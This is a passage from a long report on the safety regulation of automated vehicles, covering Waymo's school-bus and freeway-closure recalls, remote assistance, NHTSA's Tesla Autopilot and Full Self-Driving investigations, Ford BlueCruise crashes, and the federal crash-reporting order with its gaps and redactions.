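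Texas officials had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, some after the recall, and that districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo to stay away at the start and end of the school day. The NTSB, which investigates crashes but cannot issue rules, opened its own inquiry on 23 January.

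On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

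Both statements can be true, and neither shows how well the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's count covers almost a year after it. The later period could therefore contain more violations even if the fix prevented most of them. The agency's finding does show that the fix did not stop all violations.

Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it. Several months of term time without a citation would still be a real improvement if the cars met as many buses as before. To settle the question, outsiders would need the number of violations per hundred stopped buses that Waymo's cars encounter. They cannot calculate it because NHTSA treats even the total number of incidents as confidential.

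### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course, but faster. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, improved how it tracked planned closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. All the recalled cars had updated software by 29 June.

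*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) counts at least eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, so the June update had clearly failed. On 6 November Waymo updated its software again to keep cars away from closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into a lane closed off with cones a few days later. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the California DMV dates an incident with three cars on Highway 101 to 5 November. If these were the same cars, the incident happened before the November update and doesn't show that the update failed.

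The DMV then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective steps, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV also pointed to a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, which the order did not require, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the ban stays until Waymo corrects the problems.

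The DMV could not order this kind of partial restriction in 2023. It took effect six days after the Highway 101 incident, compared with 22 days for the Cruise suspension, and it left Waymo's service on city streets running. On 19 November Waymo filed a second freeway recall, this time while still working on a remedy. Filing before the remedy is ready is arguably more honest, since the cars stay off the freeway until it can be installed.

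### Remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped as it came towards a school bus that was picking up students. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the car from a distance. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

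Remote agents generally answer questions or approve a plan while the software does the driving. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about this work in February 2026 and sent NHTSA the results on 31 March. Markey (2026) found that the companies differed widely in where their agents were located, what qualifications they needed and how much delay the connection could have. Every company refused to disclose how often its agents step in. Markey accepted that remote agents can make driverless cars safer as a backup for the software, but asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use them.

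The refusal matters because many cars can need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. So many requests came at the same time that answers were late, and some cars sat in the road and added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service. If the public knew how often cars request help on a normal day, it could estimate how many agents a company would need during an event like this.

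Few binding rules govern this work. Federal safety standards apply to the vehicle and do not cover who advises it, from where or how quickly. California at least requires a company to explain its arrangements in the safety case it submits to the DMV.

Companies are relying more on remote assistance. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone recall included greater use of it for cars that end up in a closed lane, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. Remote assistance is now part of an official safety repair, although the industry will not disclose how often it is used. Outside California, it has become default practice.

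### Why a fix can reach every car and still fail

Recalls were designed for defective parts. Replacing a bad brake hose fixes the defect, and the main difficulty is getting owners to bring their cars in, so regulators pay close attention to how many vehicles have received the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within two weeks, so it soon reaches 100 percent. That figure shows that the cars have the new software, but it doesn't measure whether they now stop for school buses.

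Driverless cars may still be breaking traffic law and blocking emergency crews, partly because the same failure can have several causes. The November 2025 update stopped the software from treating a waiting car as an obstruction. It could not correct a person in Michigan who misread the scene. Both errors pose the same danger to a child crossing the road, but the recall covered only the software error.

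Another reason is that driving software has to weigh competing goals. Waymo's cars passed school buses because the system put too much weight on not blocking them, and entered roadworks partly because it put too much on avoiding other hazards. Engineers can correct the balance for situations they know about, but the correction may be wrong in others. The feature that caused the school-bus fault was already in the cars, but the fault appeared only when a routine update changed another part of the software.

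Waymo tested the school-bus update before installing it and decided for itself whether the results were good enough. NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after the last car received the fix. It had already opened one into Tesla's Autopilot recall. The agency could have asked sooner for proof that the fix worked, but it had no standard test of whether a driverless car stops for a school bus and stays stopped. The performance standards it is now developing could include one.

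## What did ten years of Tesla Autopilot investigations change?

Unlike a Waymo, a Tesla on Autopilot has a human driver who can be blamed for its mistakes, and its safety depends on whether that person keeps watching the road. Federal officials knew by 2016 that people are bad at this, and investigators spent the next ten years documenting it. Tesla has since changed its warnings, its software and a product name, but no federal standard specifies how well a car must check that its driver is paying attention.

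### Why a good system makes a poor supervisor

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, when other carmakers already sold systems that kept a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted Autopilot's ability to change lanes by itself but warned that drivers still had to pay attention (AP, 2023).

People find it very hard to keep watching a system that rarely makes mistakes. A driver will watch closely if the system makes a dangerous mistake every ten minutes, but if it makes one every ten thousand miles, the driver may go most of a year without seeing one, and every uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary. Improving the system therefore reduces its mistakes but makes the driver more likely to miss the ones that remain. Nobody can tell which effect is larger by examining the software alone.

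Psychologists described the problem long before Autopilot. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, said in Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do.

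Carmakers use sensors to try to keep drivers attentive. The older method measures torque, the twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. If the car detects none for a while, it shows a warning, then sounds one, and eventually slows down or switches the system off. But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight hung from the wheel can produce the same force as a hand. In 2021, testers at Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to make a Tesla drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla began monitoring drivers with its cabin camera the following month.

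A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and warn a driver who looks away for too long. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two weaknesses in Ford's version. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The camera also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A better camera could fix both faults, but it still could not tell what the driver was thinking about, and Cummings notes that drivers can have their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere.

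### The first inquiry and its 40 percent

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, which was running on Autopilot, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither he nor the car had braked. The NTSB later found that Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

NHTSA opened an inquiry that June and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that emergency braking systems of the time were not designed for crossing traffic, and that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. It also reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 percent, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane.

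Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data behind this figure and published its analysis in 2019. For most of the cars, NHTSA did not have a complete record of the miles driven before Autosteer was available. The missing miles made the earlier crash rate look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer became available.

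The second figure removed the support for the 40 percent claim, and NHTSA had already said in 2018 that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. But the figure does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because it comes from a small share of the cars and neither analysis accounted for whether Autosteer was on at the time of a crash.

The NTSB put more of the responsibility on Tesla. In September 2017, it concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way and that Brown had relied too heavily on Autopilot, but also that Tesla's design had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. The other five responded, but in February 2020 the NTSB complained that Tesla still had not.

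The board also asked the Department of Transportation to define what data these systems should record in a crash, and asked NHTSA to make companies report crashes and the miles driven with the systems on. These requests stayed open for more than eight years. In letters of April 2026, the board closed them as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with new ones (NTSB, 2026).

### What 956 crashes showed

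NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again on 13 August 2021, after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. In June 2022, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), the stage that usually comes before a recall.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the case, covers 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145, the Tesla left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. The 211 frontal crashes included all 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died.

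The strongest evidence is about how long the drivers had to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
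| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers were not watching the road, even though they had satisfied the attention checks Tesla used before the recall and those checks were working as designed.

Other design features made the problem worse. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. This could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The shutoff also caused confusion because cruise control stayed on. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions.

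The investigation showed a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided or made less severe, and a design that did too little to keep drivers attentive. It did not establish that Autopilot crashes more often than a human driving alone. NHTSA did not base its finding on a comparison of crash rates, Tesla did not know about every crash, and a review of crashes cannot count those that Autopilot prevented.

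NHTSA also changed how it treated inattention. In 2017, it closed an Autopilot investigation partly because drivers had a duty to pay attention. By 2023, it regarded inattention as misuse that Tesla could have foreseen, and Autopilot's weak controls against it as a safety defect.

### The recall and the question of whether it worked

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December, 57 days later and 28 months after the inquiry opened. Most of those 28 months therefore passed before the negotiations, while NHTSA was collecting and analysing crash data.

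The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the country. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would lose access to Autosteer, according to the recall text quoted by Teslarati.

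The update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 vehicles, or 90 percent, as remedied by the first report, in May 2024. By January 2026 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, which left fewer than 24,000 cars without the update. This was an excellent result by the usual measure of a recall, but as with Waymo's school-bus update, it shows only that the cars received the software.

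On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened recall query RQ24009 because it had doubts about the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same defect, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

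The agency also tested updated cars. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the remedy, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That is a serious weakness because drivers can cover the camera to avoid monitoring. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update.

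The public cannot check Tesla's side of the argument because the company requested confidentiality for its entire first response in July 2024. NHTSA therefore released no public version, according to its *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

The query still appeared to be open in December 2026, more than 31 months after it began, as NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing notice. If so, the agency has spent longer checking the remedy than obtaining it.

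### From Autopilot to Full Self-Driving

Autopilot was mainly a highway system. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, where it responds to traffic lights and makes turns, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA has opened new inquiries as Tesla has added features.

| Subject of NHTSA inquiry | Opened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot after the Williston crash | June 2016 | Closed January 2017, no defect found |
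| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | Closed April 2024 after a recall |
| Unexpected braking | 2022 | Closed July 2026, low hazard |
| Adequacy of the Autopilot recall | April 2024 | Apparently open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Smart Summon | January 2025 | Closed April 2026 after software updates |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | Apparently open |

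The visibility inquiry concerns late or missing warnings about poor camera visibility. Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. The software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, and finds that in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. An attentive driver might still have seen the danger, but one who has learned to rely on the car's warnings will assume the cameras are working if no alert comes.

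Tesla started developing an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. The company concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to under-report similar crashes. The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. No recall appears to have followed yet.

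The traffic-violation inquiry raises a different problem, because even an attentive driver may have no time to intervene. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove off while it was still red. NHTSA states that the driver remains fully responsible, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that no driver could supervise it.

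Some of these faults had appeared before. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with an earlier version of FSD, partly because they could go straight from a turn-only lane. The 2025 inquiry includes new reports of the same behaviour.

The investigation has also moved slowly. NHTSA sent Tesla its questions on 3 December 2025. In January, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was answering two other large requests, according to a log NHTSA published (NHTSA, 2026). The agency extended some deadlines to 23 February.

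Smart Summon shows that an inquiry can end with the faults fixed and no recall. The feature, which lets an owner move a Tesla around a car park with a phone, had trouble with obstacles such as gates, garage doors and parked cars. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the agency found no injuries and judged that six software updates had dealt with the problems. The updates improved obstacle detection and helped the car recognise a blocked camera, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). This was a much easier problem than Autopilot because the cars moved slowly, the damage was minor, and engineers could improve the software without changing how people behave over hours of driving.

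In July 2026, NHTSA also closed its four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Tesla's defence

Tesla has long said that its system is not self-driving and requires a fully attentive driver (The Washington Times, 2024). The company warns drivers about this, and the law supports its position. A driver who watches a film on the motorway is breaking Tesla's rules and probably traffic law.

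Tesla can also point to crashes that people wrongly blamed on its software. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB then found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

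That case is a reason for caution in interpreting the fatal crashes still appearing in federal records. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of an 82-year-old in New Jersey. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three. Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on in each case, but that alone does not show whether the system, the driver or someone else caused the crash. Tesla's redactions make the cause harder to determine.

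The defence is weaker against NHTSA's main finding, which was that Tesla could have foreseen drivers' inattention and had done too little to prevent it. The agency did not dispute that drivers were responsible, but a driver can be at fault in a crash that a better design would have made less likely.

Tesla has also undercut its own warnings. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked the company to account for 15 public statements about FSD. When a user asked on X whether it was now possible to text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel. Tesla's website advertised that FSD "Drives for You" and put the need for supervision in a footnote.

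The same letter asked Tesla to list every acceptable position for a driver's hands and every activity allowed while using FSD. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla had changed its alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime. The answers, due on 12 August, matter because the defence depends on what Tesla has told drivers to do.

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

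In 2024, NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". A 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, offers some evidence that names matter. In the survey, 48 percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", while no more than a third thought so for any other name tested.

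In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and an administrative judge agreed. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the ruling, which included a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply before the suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

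The threat of losing sales in California led Tesla to change its wording in about two months, after years of criticism had failed to. But the whole case took more than three years, and millions of people had already bought cars under the old names. The dispute is partly resolved, since one state has enforced a rule against one company, but nobody has shown that drivers pay more attention as a result.

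### Ford had the same problem

Ford's BlueCruise is a good test of whether Tesla's product names and weak checks on drivers fully explain these crashes, because Ford was more cautious. BlueCruise has a less suggestive name, allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, and watches the driver with a camera.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in Philadelphia hit a stopped car at 72 miles per hour and pushed it into a second car. The drivers of the two struck cars died. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away. In both cases, a car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicles.

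The NTSB found that the driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's central screen. This driver kept looking away and glancing back, the pattern that reset Ford's alert timer. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired, was speeding through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and had probably been using a phone. The camera would not have triggered a warning about the phone use if the phone was in the driver's line of sight.

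The crashes cannot be explained simply by BlueCruise lulling careful drivers. The driver of the stationary Honda was also impaired by alcohol, and two crashes cannot show how often BlueCruise fails. But the faults in Ford's monitoring do not depend on those circumstances. The NTSB reproduced the phone problem in a test with another driver. Ford also let drivers using BlueCruise turn off automatic emergency braking and set their speed up to 20 miles per hour over the limit, according to NTSB (2026).

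Weak safeguards are a problem across the industry, although NHTSA may well have been right that Tesla's design was the worst in its comparison. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including those of Tesla and Ford. It rated 11 as poor, two as marginal, one as acceptable and none as good.

A recall applies only to the company that files it, so Tesla's did not cover Ford, whose crashes happened within three months of it. The NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA require every new car with a Level 2 system to monitor its driver. The monitoring would have to add up short glances away from the road, detect a phone in the driver's line of sight, and give alerts quickly enough to limit how long drivers look away. The board also asked Ford to make these changes in its new cars, but it cannot compel NHTSA or Ford to act.

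Carmakers now routinely sell systems that need constant supervision, decide for themselves how strictly to check that drivers are paying attention, and hold drivers responsible when they aren't. NHTSA can challenge a particular design after enough crashes, as it did with Tesla. A general requirement would need the kind of standard that the agency hoped in 2013 to be ready to draft within four years.

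## What has mandatory crash reporting revealed, and what does it leave hidden?

NHTSA can investigate a pattern of crashes only if it knows about them, and before June 2021 it often didn't hear about crashes involving automation. That month it issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 systems. The order has since helped NHTSA find defects, but it does not require companies to report how far the vehicles drive, and it misses crashes that the companies never learn about.

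### What the older reports missed

Carmakers were already sending NHTSA "early warning" reports, which are meant to reveal defects in any kind of vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why these were of little use for monitoring automation. The reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 systems. A carmaker had to report a death only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports arrived only once a quarter, and a company that ran driverless cars built by someone else usually did not have to file any.

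Suppose a driver using lane centring died in a single-car crash and the family blamed the driver. NHTSA might never have heard about the crash from the carmaker. If the family sued a year later, the agency would have received a report, but it would not have mentioned lane centring, and by then the best evidence would have been long gone.

### Who reports, and when

The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, suppliers of automation equipment and operators of automated fleets. Drivers and owners have no duties under it.

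A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. If Autopilot switches off two seconds before a car hits a wall, Tesla must still report the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also covers failed attempts to switch a system on. Since companies must also report unverified claims, a report alone does not prove that the system was on, let alone that it caused the crash.

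The remaining conditions depend on the type of system.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
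| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise paid $1.5 million, far less than that cap, for omitting the dragging from its reports.

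### How the order became narrower

NHTSA first required the reports under a six-month emergency approval, which it then applied to extend. It amended the order in August 2021 and April 2023.

In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended eliminating the programme, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). The new administration kept the programme but narrowed it. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies also no longer had to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed. Other changes removed paperwork, such as monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and duplicate reports of the same crash.

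NHTSA has a good case for the five-day deadline. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often started several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash.

Dropping the tow-away crashes loses more information. A car that hits a barrier without setting off an air bag may have made the same mistake as a car in a fatal crash, and regulators would rather learn of the mistake from the less serious crash. NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had been most useful to its investigations. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, called the amendment "a major missed opportunity" because it did nothing about companies that fail to report crashes.

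### The request for three more years

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it collects information of this kind. Without a valid approval number, nobody has to respond. OMB last approved the crash reports on 6 March 2023, for a period of three years.

Two days before the third anniversary, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposed an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection. By 26 May, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) was requesting a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. OMB does not appear to have published a decision by December 2026. Tesla, at least, was still reporting crashes that happened in July, but a company that stopped reporting might have a legal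 defence until OMB acts.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the earlier version of the reporting requirement. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours. It estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects the requirement to cover.

The industry disputes this estimate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, argued that NHTSA counts only the time companies spend on crashes they report, even though they have to check every crash they hear about. To show the workload, it cited the roughly 18,000 crash claims and notices a year that carmakers filed under the early warning rules from 2018 to 2022. Ford's experience supports the argument, since only 8 to 14 percent of the incidents it receives turn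 out to be even potentially reportable, according to the NTSB.

The alliance wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with an international regulation. Level 2 steering assistance was available in about half of new vehicles by model year 2025, and the alliance also thinks a reporting requirement covering so many cars should be set through formal rulemaking, with public comment, rather than by order.

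NHTSA rejected the first two requests. It considers Level 2 reports necessary for finding defects. Ending them would be a mistake, because NHTSA would have to rely on early warning reports, which do not show whether the system was on. NHTSA wants the 30 seconds to account for handovers between car and driver and for drivers' confusion about which of them is in control. The alliance has a stronger point about rulemaking, and NHTSA already plans to turn the order into a regulation. The current version, issued in April 2025, expires in April 2028.

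Consumer Reports (2026) supported the three-year extension. In its survey of 2,228 American adults that January, 89 percent said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles. But it wanted two changes to the order, concerning what companies may hide and what they are expected to know.

### What the reports have led to

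NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, though its May notice does not name any. One example is its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, which it opened after finding four such crashes among reports filed under the order.

The order took effect just as the larger Autopilot investigation was getting under way, but it did not start that investigation. Reports filed under the order helped the agency assemble the 956 crashes it reviewed, and that review led to the recall of two million Teslas.

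Reports on driverless cars have been useful too. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymos that had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, partly because of crashes Waymo had reported. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over such collisions. Few of these crashes would have appeared in the early warning reports, which covered deaths and injuries.

In each case, NHTSA learned from the reports where to look and then demanded more detailed records from the company. The order has worked as what NHTSA calls an "early-warning mechanism", but it works much less well as a public record of how safe these vehicles are.

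### What Tesla blacks out

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The order directs companies to keep such requests "narrowly tailored" and to mark the specific words they want hidden in a narrative.

Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). It also redacts the other two items in nearly all of those reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives.

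The public reports still show the city, the month, the type of road and the car's speed before the crash. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) matches these details, along with the recorded time, to police and news accounts of fatal crashes. In one such crash, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, in July 2026, a Tesla turning left failed to give way to a motorcycle, and three people died. The report that Lambert matched to the crash lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car as turning left at 20 miles per hour, but it does not show whether the software or the driver made the turn.

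NHTSA can still find defects because it receives the full text, but redaction prevents researchers, rival carmakers and victims' families from checking whether the agency has missed any.

Tesla classes the hidden details as confidential business information. A crash narrative could reveal something about how the software works, and Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but that would justify removing only a sentence or two. Tesla's largest competitors publish their narratives, so it is hard to see why the whole account of a crash on a public road should be a trade secret.

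When a company properly claims that information is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request. In May 2026 the agency promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more. Meanwhile, Tesla redacts nearly everything by default, although the order calls for companies to redact little.

### Crashes the carmaker never hears about

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, complaints, lawsuits and data sent by the car, but its order does not require a company to find out whether crashes have happened.

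Ford did not learn promptly of either of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in early 2024. It learned of the one in San Antonio nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum, and of the one in Philadelphia about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. The other data programmes Ford uses to monitor BlueCruise's performance did not transmit air bag deployments.

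The same weakness probably distorts the national figures. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. The next two carmakers reported 99 and 60, and nine reported fewer than ten each. Yet 54 percent of model-year 2023 vehicles from nine other large carmakers had both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together amount to a Level 2 system.

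Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in crashes, since Tesla's systems work on more kinds of road and its owners may use them more. But the companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, while Ford listed such data as the source for only two of its 35 reports. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

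The notice rule therefore puts well-informed companies at a disadvantage. A carmaker whose cars report every air bag deployment will have a longer public list of crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify their crashes. The NTSB went further and recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. More cars would then send data about their owners, so a rule would need to limit what they send. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from "any" source.

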